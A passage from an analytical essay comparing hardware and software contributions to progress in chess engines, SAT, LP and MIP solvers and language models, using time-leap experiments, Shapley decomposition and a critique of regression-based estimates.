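| Gap of 853 points | 362 | 30% |
| Rebel's SSDF rating lowered by 100 | 374 | 28% |
| 80 Elo for each doubling of speed | 612 | 39% |

So 23% falls within a wide range, but software has the larger share in every row. The shares would be equal only if the two lists were misaligned by 667 points.

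Answering the time-leap question does not require the SSDF rating. Stockfish 8 would search about 167,000 nodes per move on a 90 MHz Pentium at 22.5 seconds per move, which corresponds to a rating of roughly 2990 on the ladder.

| | 90 MHz Pentium | Modern core |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2415 (SSDF) | 2689 |
| Stockfish | about 2990 (version 8) | 3630 (version 13) |

A modern engine on a 1990s machine rates about 300 points higher than a 1990s engine on a modern machine, with both ratings tied to CCRL's list. The table mixes thinking times and two versions of Stockfish. Still, the gap is several times the estimated error of either rating, and the newer Stockfish would presumably have done better than version 8.

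### How much slower must Stockfish be?

Christiano's method of slowing one engine until the match is even avoids relying on rating lists or extreme scores. Christiano guessed from the graph for Stockfish 8 that Stockfish 13 would match Rebel at about 20,000 nodes per move, and asked for a test. On a laptop, hippke confirmed the guess, finding approximate parity when Stockfish 13 had 20,000 nodes per move and Rebel had 16 million, a factor of 800.

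The node ratio of about 800 seems to be a ratio of thinking times, which avoids comparing nodes between programs. The same comment lists 21 seconds per move for Rebel and 0.026 for Stockfish, also a factor of about 800, so Rebel's node count was apparently calculated by multiplying its thinking time by Stockfish's speed.

If one core became 200 times as fast over the period, Stockfish 13 could lose that entire speedup and still have four times the computation it needs to match Rebel, provided it could run on a Pentium at all. This comparison is between single cores, and Rebel 6 ran on only one. A 16-core desktop from 2021 ran Stockfish more than 11,000 times as fast as the 75 MHz Pentium did, and a version of Rebel that could use all the cores well might have reversed the result.

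This factor also provides a check on the 941-point gap. Stockfish 8 lost about 800 points on the ladder when it went from 16 million nodes to 20,000. The two figures agree reasonably well, given that the second comes from a different version of Stockfish and is the sum of ten uneven steps.

### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

A smaller experiment covered the eight years from 2013 to 2021. For each year, hippke chose a good desktop processor costing less than $1,000. Running Stockfish, the 2013 processor searched 10 million nodes per second and the 2021 processor searched 78 million, about 8 times as many. In games of 30 seconds or less, Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computation as Stockfish 13 to match it, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35. A later check of only ten games, at 10 million nodes per move against 375,000, gave a factor of 27.

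The new software on the old hardware would therefore win again. On a 2013 computer, Stockfish 13 would have 1/8 of its opponent's computing power, and it needs only about 1/32 to match it.

Giving Stockfish 3 eight times as much computation raised its rating by 189 points. That is 50% of Stockfish 13's 379-point lead over it on CCRL's list, and 30% of the 631-point lead in the Stockfish team's own tests, in which the versions play each other. From these percentages, hippke concluded that computing power explains 30–50% of recent progress in chess engines and algorithms explain the remaining 50–70%.

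The 50% for Stockfish is the hardware gain divided by the software gain, while the 23% for Rebel is hardware's share of the total gain. The team's tests gave both versions of Stockfish equal computing power, and CCRL apparently did too, so the gaps of 631 and 379 points measure software alone. With hardware's 189 points added, the total gain from Stockfish 3 on the old computer to Stockfish 13 on the new one is 189 + 379 = 568 points, or 189 + 631 = 820, and hardware's share is 33% or 23%. Calculated in the same way, the two periods give nearly the same share, although the post presents the drop from 50% over about ten years to 22% over 25 as a sign that hardware matters less over longer periods.

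### Why matches between versions exaggerate progress

An improvement to a chess engine can change more results against the engine's previous version than against an unrelated engine. For example, if a new version differs only in detecting a certain kind of attack two moves earlier, the two versions evaluate most positions alike, so most of their games are drawn and the attack decides nearly all the rest. The old version can't exploit the new one's remaining weaknesses, because it has the same ones. Against an unrelated engine, other strengths and weaknesses decide many of the games. Stockfish's developers also select changes by how well they do against the existing version, which favours improvements that show up in such matches.

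Other differences between the two sources, such as the choice of opening positions, may have contributed to the gap between 379 and 631. *Useful data*, a page from the Stockfish project's wiki, reports tournaments between versions 7 to 15 with three sets of openings. Version 15 was 661 points ahead of version 7 with one set and 555 with another. Longer games also usually reduce rating differences. On the list of the Computer Chess Index (2026), Stockfish 18 leads Stockfish 11 by 395 points in short games, 244 in long ones and 225 in very long ones.

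The ladder for Stockfish 8 comes entirely from matches between copies of that engine. If self-play exaggerated the rating differences by the ratio of 631 to 379, the real loss down to 68,000 nodes per move would be 300 points instead of 500. Stockfish 8 would then have been rated about 3000 at that speed, and would have reached Kasparov's level on an even slower computer. Correcting for self-play would therefore strengthen the case for software when the new engine runs on the old machine, but it would weaken the 631-point estimate of progress since Stockfish 3.

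### Newer tests with unequal time

Later experiments have mostly run both engines on one machine and given the older one more time. The most careful is in *Useful data*, which compares Stockfish 14, from July 2021, with Stockfish 17, from September 2024, in about 72,000 games per setting. In games of 10 seconds plus a tenth of a second per move, Stockfish 14 needs about 6 times as much time to match Stockfish 17. In games six times as long, the page gives a factor of 16. This is an extrapolation, because the testers tried factors only up to 8, and Stockfish 17 was still ahead at 8.

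A compute factor is also a better measure than a difference in Elo because, in these results, it varies much less with the choice of openings. With equal time in the short games, Stockfish 17 led by 165 Elo points with one set of openings and 108 with another. The time factors for parity, interpolated from the same data, are about 6.5 and 5.3.

In *Stockfish 1 with 12 threads and 2 hours vs Stockfish 17.1*, the hobbyist Omnius8472 (2025) tried a far larger handicap, giving a 2011 version of Stockfish two hours for a game and a 2025 version one minute. The 2025 version won as Black. Omnius8472 concluded that extra time could never make an old engine as strong as today's best, but a single game cannot establish that.

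The largest handicap appears in the TalkChess thread *The future of computer chess* (2025). Fruit 2.1, a leading engine of 2005, had 1,000 times as much time as an April 2020 version of Stockfish that didn't yet use a neural network. They played on one core of a 2020 computer, and the user syzygy called the result a crushing defeat for Fruit. syzygy estimated that a single core became less than 10 times as fast between 2005 and 2020, so the gain from software was more than 100 times as large as the gain from hardware. Another user, chrisw, objected that modern programs also depend on plenty of memory. syzygy replied that 512 MB would be more than enough for this Stockfish, and that his own computer had 2 GB in 2005.

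The result is hard to reconcile with the factor of 800 for Rebel. Fruit was about ten years newer than Rebel 6 and surely stronger, and its opponent was older than Stockfish 13, so Fruit should have needed a smaller factor. Longer thinking times could explain the discrepancy. Stockfish had only a fortieth of a second per move against Rebel, and the factor rose with game length in the tests of versions 14 and 17.

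## What goes wrong when software runs on a machine from another period?

Programs often do badly on a machine from another period for reasons mostly unrelated to the machine's speed or the quality of the algorithms. An old program may be lost or broken, and even a working one can use only part of a new computer. A new program may need more memory than an old computer has, or instructions that its processor lacks. Testers can fix some of these problems, but each fix changes what the experiment compares.

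### Finding programs that still run

Fichte and colleagues compared their search for SAT solvers from around 2000 to digging through a burnt library. Some web addresses led to unrelated sites, and some authors had moved and taken their pages with them. Two researchers, Dave Mitchell and João Marques-Silva, supplied source code from their old disks or mailboxes.

Siege survives only as an executable, because its author has retired and the source code seems to be lost. It still runs on current Linux systems in a compatibility mode for 32-bit programs. BerkMin, another leading solver of the time, turned up in a backup of earlier experiments, but that copy needs an old version of glibc, the library of basic functions that most Linux programs depend on. The group found this version in an old Red Hat release but couldn't get it to work on a modern system. BerkMin's developers didn't reply to a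 request for the source code.

Such losses put old solvers on new hardware at a disadvantage, since the missing program may have been one of the best. BerkMin did run in the later SAT Museum, where it solved more than twice as many formulas from the 2022 competition set as zChaff, so it would probably have improved the old solvers' result in the first count.

Even with the source code, a test of an old solver can be unfair. Fichte and colleagues had to edit several old solvers before a modern compiler could compile them. The 64-bit versions often crashed or solved fewer formulas than the 32-bit versions. The researchers suspect that the code relies on number sizes that have since changed, or manages memory carelessly. For example, a program that stores a 64-bit memory address in a 32-bit number loses half of the address. They therefore used 32-bit versions. Someone who had tried only the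 64-bit versions might have blamed the old algorithms for the failures.

New programs can be just as hard to run on old machines. In the TalkChess thread *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !*, the user hammerklavier described trying for more than two years to compile Stockfish for processors older than the Pentium II. Only version 6 worked. Another user, bnemias, explained that later versions use a newer C++ standard, which old compilers don't support. This weakens tests of new software on old hardware, because they have to use an older version instead of the newest one.

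The SAT group avoided this problem by installing a 2019 release of the Debian operating system on the 1999 computer and using a modern compiler. It could not use an old release on both machines, because old releases lack drivers for new hardware. The group considers this fair, since operating systems and compilers are part of software progress too. But the results for old hardware then include 20 years of improvements to software other than the solvers.

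### Memory

Fichte and colleagues rejected their Pentium II because its cache controller can handle only 512 MB of memory, half of what a current operating system and solver need. The Pentium III they chose had 1.5 GB. This helped the new solvers on the old hardware, because a typical home computer of 1999 had far less memory.

The limit of 512 MB per run put the new hardware at a disadvantage. It probably had little effect on the 200 formulas in the experiment, but it would have mattered more for the very large ones that the group left out.

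Even without the limit, the old solvers couldn't have used all of the new computer's 128 GB, because a 32-bit program can address at most 4 GB. The slides for *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* give a rule of thumb that a computer with 1 GB in 2001 corresponds to one with 1 TB now. That is about a thousandfold increase in memory, while a single program runs only about 20 times as fast.

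Chess engines are less sensitive to memory, which they use mainly for a hash table of positions they have already searched. The 2020 simulation of Stockfish 8 at 1990s speeds used a 1 GB table, far more than any home computer of the time could hold. The extra memory probably helped the new engine only slightly, because a slow computer also fills its table slowly. At 6,200 nodes per second, a 75 MHz Pentium searches about 140,000 positions in a 22.5-second move. Stockfish uses about 10 bytes per entry, so even a 16 MB table has room for roughly 1.5 million positions, or more than ten moves' worth.

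### A champion that did badly on the old computer

MapleSat19, the winner of the 2019 SAT Race, came well behind Glucose and CaDiCaL on the 1999 computer. The next table uses the first count from the SAT experiment and includes solvers that weren't in the contest. The last column shows the number of formulas each solver solved on the old computer as a percentage of its total on the new one.

| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer | Share kept |
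|---|---|---|---|
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 | 39% |
| Lingeling (2019) | 70 | 179 | 39% |
| Lingeling (2013) | 87 | 186 | 47% |
| MiniSat (2008) | 84 | 178 | 47% |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 | 52% |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 | 56% |

Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation. They suspected advanced data structures, the rules for learning clauses and restarting the search, and strong tuning for modern hardware, but they didn't test any of these. Inprocessing, in which the solver pauses its search to simplify the formula again, seems an unlikely cause even though it takes advantage of modern processors, because CaDiCaL uses it too and did much better on the old computer.

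MapleSat19 may need a lot of computation before its methods help, or something specific to the old machine, such as a small cache, may slow it down more than it slows other solvers. To distinguish these explanations, one could count how many formulas each solver finished on the 2019 computer within a much shorter time limit. If MapleSat19 also falls behind Glucose there, the amount of computation is the likelier cause. The group's published running times should be enough for a first check.

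In the recount, the new solvers on the old computer solved an average of 92 formulas, and the old solvers on the new computer averaged 91. If MapleSat19 had solved as many formulas on the old computer as CaDiCaL did, the new solvers' average would have been 102, and newer software would have clearly beaten newer hardware.

Fichte and colleagues decided against an open call for solvers partly because they expected developers to adapt modern solvers to the Pentium III, which they thought would distort the comparison. It would if the aim is to test how well today's software runs on an old computer, but adapted solvers would show how much today's knowledge could have helped someone who had only that computer. In chess, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* tentatively puts the speed lost by running Stockfish 8 unchanged on old machines at "a factor of a few".

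Stockfish may otherwise suit old computers quite well, by accident. Its developers test most changes in very short games, often with 10 seconds plus a tenth of a second per move. A game of 60 moves allows about 0.27 seconds per move, or 270,000 nodes at a million nodes per second. In the 2016 TalkChess thread *[Oldies] What's the speed of a recent SF on a 80486-33 MHz*, Eelco de Groot pointed out that an old Pentium can search about as much in 30 seconds. The developers have therefore tuned Stockfish for roughly as much searching per move as a 1990s computer could do in a slow game. SAT developers, by contrast, tune for competitions that run on modern machines with long time limits.

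### Hardware that old programs can't use

Old programs benefit automatically from some hardware improvements but not others. The next table is based on the list in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*.

| Improvement | What an old program needs to benefit fully |
|---|---|
| Higher clock speed and faster memory | Nothing |
| More efficient processing of instructions | Recompiling |
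| New instructions | At least recompiling, sometimes specially written routines |
| 64-bit processing | Partly rewritten code |
| More cores | Redesigned algorithms |

The new instructions include vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. Recompiling was also at issue in the dispute over Crafty and Rebel, and siege can't be recompiled.

Much of the unused capacity is in idle cores. Measurements by Koch's group suggest that eight copies of an old program, one on each core of the i7, would together do about 75 times the work of the Pentium III, while a single copy does about 20 times. A single old MIP solver would therefore leave nearly three-quarters of that capacity unused. This puts old solvers on new hardware at a disadvantage, but a smaller one than the number of cores suggests, because new programs also make poor use of many cores. GAMS (2026), which sells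 optimisation software, ran two parallel codes with only 10 workers each in its November benchmark. In experiments with the codes' developers, more workers didn't improve the results and sometimes made them worse.

According to Koch's slides, interior-point methods have gained much more from hardware changes than the simplex algorithm has. The hardware gain measured in an LP experiment could therefore depend on which method the old code uses.

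### Hardware that new programs need

The opposite problem occurs when a new program depends on hardware the old computer doesn't have. For this reason, none of the new LP and MIP codes would run on the Pentium III. Still newer codes use graphics processors (GPUs), which perform the same operation on thousands of numbers at once.

In 2020, Koch's group knew of no leading LP or MIP solver that used a GPU. GPUs are best at processing dense tables of numbers, while these solvers work with tables that are mostly zeros. In October 2026, GAMS wrote that the impact of GPUs on mathematical optimisation had long been limited but was changing.

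The change came first in LP solving, with methods such as PDLP. The simplex and barrier methods repeatedly solve systems of equations. PDLP instead takes many steps that each need little computation, mainly multiplying the constraint table by a list of numbers, which GPUs can do very quickly. Hans Mittelmann of Arizona State University, who runs long-standing benchmarks of optimisation codes, compared the two approaches on 65 LPs. The next table shows some of the results from the March 2026 update of *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (Mittelmann, 2019). The times are shifted geometric means, and the H100 is an Nvidia GPU.

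| Code | Processor | Average time | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPT | Intel | 25.3 s | 65 |
| COPT, GPU version | H100 | 21.2 s | 64 |
| cuOpt | H100 | 22.4 s | 62 |
| PDLP | Intel | 421 s | 50 |
| cuPDLP | H100 | 47.1 s | 56 |

On an ordinary processor, PDLP took about 17 times as long as COPT. The GPU version, cuPDLP, took less than twice as long on a GPU as COPT did on the Intel processor. PDLP would probably look like a step backwards on a Pentium III, because much of its value appears only on hardware that didn't exist in 2001.

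For LPs of this size, a GPU is useful but not yet essential, since the best code on an ordinary processor was almost as fast as the best one on the H100. On the newer B200 GPU, the best average fell to 15.1 seconds. GPU codes can also solve some far larger problems. One such code, HPR-LP, took 41 minutes on the B200 to solve an LP with 250 million variables and about a billion non-zero entries in its constraint table. At eight bytes each, those entries alone take up about 8 GB, twice what a 32-bit program can address. Neither an old solver on new hardware nor a new solver on old hardware could solve such a problem.

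GPU codes are still well behind in MIP solving. Mittelmann also reports a test of how quickly codes find good solutions to 233 MIPs. cuOpt, running on an H100, found solutions to 225, more than any of the three open-source codes on ordinary processors. But it proved only 57 of its solutions optimal, while the open-source code HiGHS proved 97 and commercial codes averaged 180. For now, a time-leap experiment with MIP codes could leave out GPUs without excluding the best new solvers.

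Chess engines have changed in a similar way. Since version 12, released in 2020, Stockfish has used a neural network to evaluate positions. The network is small enough for an ordinary processor, but it depends on vector instructions for much of its speed, and a 486 or an early Pentium has none. A recent Stockfish would therefore lose more speed on old hardware than version 8 would. In *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !*, one user argued that developers could get around this by shrinking the network to suit any older machine. The user wrote that most of the network's bulk is in the first layer, and that something similar could probably run even on computers of the 1960s. This is plausible, but such a network would be weaker, and nobody in the discussion had built one to measure the loss.

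### Real, emulated and simulated old computers

Testing on a real old computer takes a long time. At 22.5 seconds per move, a game of 60 moves lasts 45 minutes, so 1,000 games would take a month. Most chess experiments therefore simulate old hardware by limiting an engine's thinking time or nodes on a modern machine. To set the limit, the tester has to know how fast the old computer was.

MIPS ratings are a poor guide to how fast a program will run on a machine from another period. An AMD Ryzen 1800 is rated at 304,510 MIPS and searches 14,377,000 nodes per second with Stockfish 9, while a 150 MHz Pentium is rated at 282 MIPS and searches 5,626. The Ryzen is about 1,080 times as fast by MIPS, but it runs Stockfish about 2,560 times as fast. A tester who simulated the Pentium by scaling the Ryzen's speed down by MIPS would allow it about 13,300 nodes per second, more than twice its real speed,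 which would favour the new software on old hardware.

Processors have improved faster than memory, which alone would suggest the opposite result. A 100 MHz 486 waited about 15 clock cycles for data from memory, while a recent Intel processor can wait about 100. Larger caches and 64-bit instructions, which suit the way Stockfish stores the board, probably more than make up for the longer wait.

Measuring the engine's speed on a real machine avoids the conversion. The next table shows the speeds hammerklavier measured with Stockfish 6 in *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !*.

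| Computer | Memory | Nodes per second |
|---|---|---|
| 386DX, 33 MHz | 16 MB | about 1,000 |
| 486DX, 33 MHz | 48 MB | 1,000–2,000 |
| AMD 5x86 (a fast 486), 133 MHz | 48 MB | 1,400–2,000 |
| Pentium, 75 MHz | 64 MB | 6,200–7,500 |

These figures are rough too. The original post gives 500 nodes per second for the 486DX, rising to 1,000 after three minutes, while a later caption in the thread gives about 2,000. The Pentium was at least three times as fast as the AMD chip despite its lower clock speed, partly because hammerklavier compiled Stockfish specifically for the Pentium but used a 386 version on the AMD. It was also faster than the 150 MHz Pentium running Stockfish 9. The program's version and how it is compiled can evidently change the result by a factor of two or more.

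It is also easy to misapply speeds measured with one version of a program to another. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* lists 6,200 nodes per second for Stockfish 8 on a 75 MHz Pentium and 1,000 on a 33 MHz 386. Both figures match the measurements of Stockfish 6 and probably come from them.

An emulator, a program that imitates another computer's processor, seems like a good compromise. In the TalkChess thread *Old code (dedicated comp) vs New code (Stockfish) Tournament* (2021), Christian Petersen ran Stockfish 13 on an emulated Motorola 68k processor, slowed to 45 MHz by his estimate. Stockfish searched 291 nodes per second. It won all 25 games against Mephisto Amsterdam, a 1980s chess computer, and scored 92% in 59 games against the stronger Mephisto Genius, although it seems to have had more time per move in that match.

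But an emulator can run a program correctly at the wrong speed. Quinten Kock pointed out that QEMU, a common emulator, doesn't reproduce the timing of old hardware, and recommended PCem, which tries to. Petersen agreed that PCem might have been better. The 45 MHz figure is therefore only nominal, and the error could favour either engine.

Cutting an engine's thinking time is simpler, but it stops working when the time is very short. In *[Oldies] What's the speed of a recent SF on a 80486-33 MHz*, a user called MikeB modified Stockfish to imitate a 33 MHz 486. With 1/2,400 of its normal time, the modified engine beat Zappa 1.1, rated 2604, by 27.5 to 12.5. MikeB concluded that Stockfish might reach 2700 to 2800 on a 486.

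This is probably too high, because Stockfish seems to have had more time than intended. MikeB also posted games played with 1/12,000 of the normal time, which should have left less than a fifth of a millisecond per move. The game records show 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per move and search depths mostly between 6 and 10 plies. Delays in the software that ran the games may explain the recorded times, but not the depths. A fifth of a millisecond is enough for only a few hundred nodes, and in Petersen's games Stockfish needed about 13,000 nodes to reach 10 or 11 plies.

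MikeB ran into the same limit with a later version, which had a setting that halved the thinking time at each step. Steps 18, 19 and 20 were almost indistinguishable in games of three minutes plus three seconds per move, but differed noticeably in games five times as long. Limiting the number of nodes instead of the time avoids this problem, because the engine then stops at the same point however short the search is.

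## Can a swap say what share of progress is due to hardware?

A swap can show whether hardware or software contributed more on a given measure, but it can't determine the share of each. In the SAT experiment, hardware's share of the gain ranged from 20% to 70%, depending on whether one counts the new computer or the new solvers first. The range is this wide because about half of the gain appeared only when the new solvers ran on the new computer.

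### Two routes through the four-cell table

The table shows how many of the 200 formulas the average solver solved in the first count.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| **Old solvers** | 52.7 | 80 |
| **New solvers** | 93.7 | 191 |

The total gain, from old solvers on the old computer to new solvers on the new one, is 191 − 52.7 = 138.3 formulas. One can break it down by changing the computer and the solvers one at a time, in either order:

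- **Computer first:** the new computer adds 80 − 52.7 = 27.3 formulas, and the new solvers then add 191 − 80 = 111.
- **Solvers first:** the new solvers add 93.7 − 52.7 = 41 formulas, and the new computer then adds 191 − 93.7 = 97.3.

Hardware's share is 20% (27.3/138.3) if the computer is upgraded first and 70% (97.3/138.3) if the solvers are. These shares follow from the published counts, but Fichte and colleagues didn't calculate them. They concluded that progress in algorithms had at least as much impact as progress in hardware.

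The new computer adds 70 more formulas when it comes second than when it comes first (97.3 − 27.3), and so do the new solvers (111 − 41). These 70 formulas are the interaction, and they always count towards whichever change comes second.

Computers and solvers improved side by side, so the order can't be settled from history, though a practical question sometimes settles it. Someone stuck with a 1999 computer would have gained 41 formulas from two decades of solver research. A funding agency that expected computers to improve anyway could have valued the same research at 111 formulas. Christiano made a similar point about chess in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, that measures of software progress are sensitive to the hardware used for the test.

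The chess splits measure the hardware gain first, with the old program, and then the software gain on the new machine. Hyatt did this with Crafty, and hippke with Stockfish 3 and 13. Any interaction between hardware and software therefore counts as software. If Crafty's newer version has a smaller lead on slow machines, as Hyatt and Dailey both suspected, measuring software first would give hardware more than Hyatt's two-thirds.

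### Averaging the two orders

The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids the choice of order by averaging what a factor adds over all possible orders. For the SAT averages, hardware gets (27.3 + 97.3)/2 = 62.3 formulas, or 45% of the gain. Software gets (41 + 111)/2 = 76 formulas, or 55%.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used this method to divide progress in image recognition between algorithms, computing power and data. Three factors can be ordered in six ways, so they averaged over all six. Unlike the SAT group, which measured all four of its cells, they had to predict most of the combinations from a formula fitted to published results, because nobody had trained, for example, a 2012 design with the computing power of 2021.

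With two factors, the Shapley value gives each factor half of the interaction. This is a reasonable convention because the shares add up to the whole gain and don't favour either factor. But no measurement could show that 35 of the 70 formulas are due to the computer, because on balance those 70 required both the new computer and the new solvers.

The next table shows the same calculation of hardware's share of the gain for the recount, which used different old solvers, and for the virtual best solvers.

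| Measure | Computer first | Solvers first | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average solver, first count | 20% | 70% | 45% |
| Average solver, recount | 34% | 65% | 49% |
| Virtual best solver, first count | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| Virtual best solver, recount | 56% | 51% | 53% |

The averaged share stays near one half, while the shares for a single order vary a great deal. In the last row, the order hardly matters because the interaction is small, at −7 formulas. This is probably due to the test set, since the virtual best new solver solved 198 of the 200 formulas on the new computer, which left almost no room for the two improvements to reinforce each other. A harder set of formulas might well have produced a large interaction again.

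Testing more dates would make the order less important. Going from 1999 to 2019 in several short steps leaves only a small interaction in each step, so it matters less how one divides it. The SAT group had the machines for this, since its ten systems included computers from 2002, 2004, 2007, 2009 and 2013, but it limited the experiment to two dates because of the physical effort.

### What the mixed cells can settle

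Although the shares depend on the order, the ranking doesn't. Call the four results *a* (old-on-old), *b* (old-on-new), *c* (new-on-old) and *d* (new-on-new). Software's gain minus hardware's gain is

- (c − a) − (b − a) = c − b, if one measures each gain from the old native pairing;
- (d − b) − (d − c) = c − b, if one measures each gain as the last step to the new native pairing.

Both differences equal the gap between the mixed cells. In the SAT experiment, that gap is 93.7 − 80 = 13.7 formulas, which is also 41 − 27.3 and 111 − 97.3. The Shapley values differ by the same amount.

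But the comparison has to treat hardware and software alike. Following a single route through the table doesn't do this, because the gain from the second change includes the interaction and the gain from the first doesn't. If the computer is changed first, software has the larger gain, 111 to 27.3. If the solvers are changed first, hardware does, 97.3 to 41.

The ranking doesn't depend on the native pairings, so a tester who only wants to know which side contributed more can skip them. The upper limit of 200 formulas distorts the result for new solvers on the new computer, but it doesn't affect the ranking because the results for both mixed pairings are far below it.

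The ranking also survives any change of scale that keeps larger results larger. The shares don't. One could, for example, take the logarithm of the number of formulas solved, so that going from 50 to 100 counts as much as going from 100 to 200. Or one could use the log-odds, the logarithm of solved formulas divided by unsolved ones, on which the last few formulas count for a lot. This is hardware's share of the SAT gain on each scale, using the averages from the first count:

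| Scale | Computer first | Solvers first | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas solved | 20% | 70% | 45% |
| Logarithm of formulas solved | 32% | 55% | 44% |
| Log-odds | 15% | 78% | 47% |

Software is ahead of hardware on all three scales when the two sides are treated alike. The averaged share changes little from scale to scale here. Similarly, when Erdil and Besiroglu switched from accuracy to log-odds, the share they attributed to algorithms changed by less than two percentage points in every comparison.

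Replacing the average solver with the virtual best solver changes more than the scale. It uses different information about the solvers, so it can reverse the ranking. In the recount, software leads by 1.7 formulas on the average solver, but hardware leads by 10 on the virtual best solver. The algebra shows that the ranking doesn't depend on the order, but this doesn't make a narrow lead reliable.

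### Does it make sense to multiply speed-ups?

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* calculates a total speed-up of 1,000 for MIPs by changing the computer first. It multiplies a factor of 20 for moving old code to the new computer by a factor of 50 for switching to new codes there. The product is a fair estimate of the total if the factor of 20 holds for MIPs as well as LPs.

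We can call 20 *the* contribution of hardware and 50 *the* contribution of software only if we also assume that new codes gain as much from new hardware as old codes do. Nobody has measured this, because the new codes don't run on the Pentium III. Erdil and Besiroglu mistakenly say that the study ran new solvers on old hardware.

Suppose the assumption is true and a MIP takes 1,000 seconds with the old code on the old computer. The new computer alone cuts this to 50 seconds, the new code alone to 20, and both together to 1. If the new computer is counted first, it accounts for 950 of the 999 seconds saved, or 95%. If it is counted second, it accounts for 19 seconds, or 2%. Seconds are evidently a poor unit for dividing up a speed-up, because the computer's share depends on the order in which the changes are counted.

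Logarithms solve this problem, because they turn multiplication into addition. The interaction disappears, and hardware's share is the same in either order:

- for MIPs, log 20 / log 1,000 = 43%;
- for LPs, where the software factor is 9 and the total is 180, log 20 / log 180 = 58%.

Hardware's share can be very different for a single problem. If hardware made each of the nine MIPs for which Koch's group published total speed-ups 20 times faster to solve, its share would range from 86% (for a total speed-up of 33) to 28% (for one of 43,725).

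If the assumption is false, the order matters again, even with logarithms. Say the new MIP codes run 40 times as fast on the new computer as they would on the old one, because they can use several cores. On the old computer, they would then be only 1,000/40 = 25 times as fast as the old codes, not 50. Hardware's share would be 43% if the computer is upgraded first and 53% if the codes are.

The same reasoning shows how wrong the assumption would have to be to change the winner. The old MIP codes gain a factor of 20 from the new computer. For the new codes on the old computer to do no better than that, they would have to gain a factor of 1,000/20 = 50 from new hardware. That seems unlikely but not impossible. The i7's eight cores can together do about 75 times the work of the Pentium III, but a single MIP solver can't use them that efficiently.

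For LPs, hardware would lose its lead only if the new codes ran less than 180/20 = 9 times as fast on the new computer as on the old one. When the group tested old code on 33 LPs, the smallest speedup from the new computer was a factor of 16. So it is fairly likely that software leads on MIPs and hardware leads on LPs, at least for problems that the old codes could solve.

Research on language models shows that multiplying separately measured savings can greatly overstate their combined effect. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without various innovations of the previous decade. When multiplied, the individual savings implied that a modern model would need 21.7 times less computation than an older design called an LSTM, but the measured factor was 7.9. That gap reflects interactions between pieces of software,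 but the researchers also found an interaction between software and computing power. The advantage of the transformer, the design behind current language models, over the LSTM grew as they trained both with more computation. A software factor measured on large computers can therefore be far too high for small ones.

### Why a regression gives a different answer

Most fields have no working collection of old programs and computers, so researchers often turn to statistics. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, gathered historical data on five fields and fitted a line relating performance to the logarithm of computing power. They report that computing power explains 49% to 94% of the improvements:

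| Field | Variation explained by computing power |
|---|---|
| Chess | 88% |
| Go | 49% |
| Weather forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 85% |

These percentages are values of R², which measures how closely the data points follow the fitted line, not hardware's share of the gain. Suppose computing power doubles every year, and each year faster hardware adds 20 Elo to the best chess program and better software adds 30. Ratings would then rise by exactly 50 Elo with every doubling, so all the data points would lie on the line and R² would be 100%. The regression would attribute the whole gain to computing power, even though hardware's actual share was 40%.

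The regression can't separate the two because nearly all of its data points are native pairings, in which programs ran on computers of their own era. The mixed cells, which determine the ranking, are missing. Thompson and colleagues partly acknowledge this in their conclusion, where they credit computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it". In the four-cell table, this counts at least the interaction as hardware, much as the solvers-first route does.

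Their data on protein folding contain a good example of the difference between R² and the size of an effect. In one set of experiments, a research group ran its folding program with more and more computing power and changed nothing else. Computing power explained 77% to 97% of the variation, which, as Thompson and colleagues remark, isn't surprising when nothing else varies. Yet according to their regression table, ten times as much computing raised the accuracy score by less than one point out of 100. (The text gives improvements of 3% to 8%, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.)

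Two quantities that both rise over time will be correlated even if neither affects the other. To guard against this, the researchers also compared the *changes* from one data point to the next. R² then fell from 88% to 3% for chess and from 49% to 24% for Go. This shows that the 88% comes mostly from the shared upward trend. Computing power may still matter for chess, because the test misses any benefit that takes programmers a few years to realise.

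Hardware could still account for most of the progress in chess over the whole period from 1957 to 2019. The fitted line rises by 242 Elo for every tenfold increase in computing power, or 73 per doubling. Hyatt measured 76 and 88 when he slowed a single program, so software progress may not have inflated the slope much. But the comparison is rough, because the study measures computing power in positions per second, which depends on the program as well as the machine.

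Other studies try to separate the two statistically. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) examines how much time language models save professionals on work tasks. It attributes 56% of the improvement between models to the computing power used to train them and 44% to algorithms. The 44% is the share that computing power doesn't explain, so it also includes users getting better at working with the models.

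In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a formula that includes the size of a model's training run and its year of publication, with the year standing in for better algorithms. They estimated that since 2014 computing power had grown about a million-fold, and that better algorithms were equivalent to a further 22,000-fold increase. On a logarithmic scale, computing power accounts for 58% of the total. When they instead applied the Shapley value to the models' prediction errors, computing power accounted for 60% to 95%. Computing power has the larger share by both methods, but the size of that share depends on the scale and on which models one compares.

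Ho and colleagues warn that their data make it hard to separate the effects of better algorithms from those of larger training runs, since researchers tended to introduce both at the same time. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) examines a related problem. Developers choose how much data and computing power to use, and may base that choice on how good their algorithms are. If those with the best algorithms also use the most data, the regression counts part of the algorithms' effect as an effect of data. If good algorithms let a developer manage with less data, the error goes the other way.

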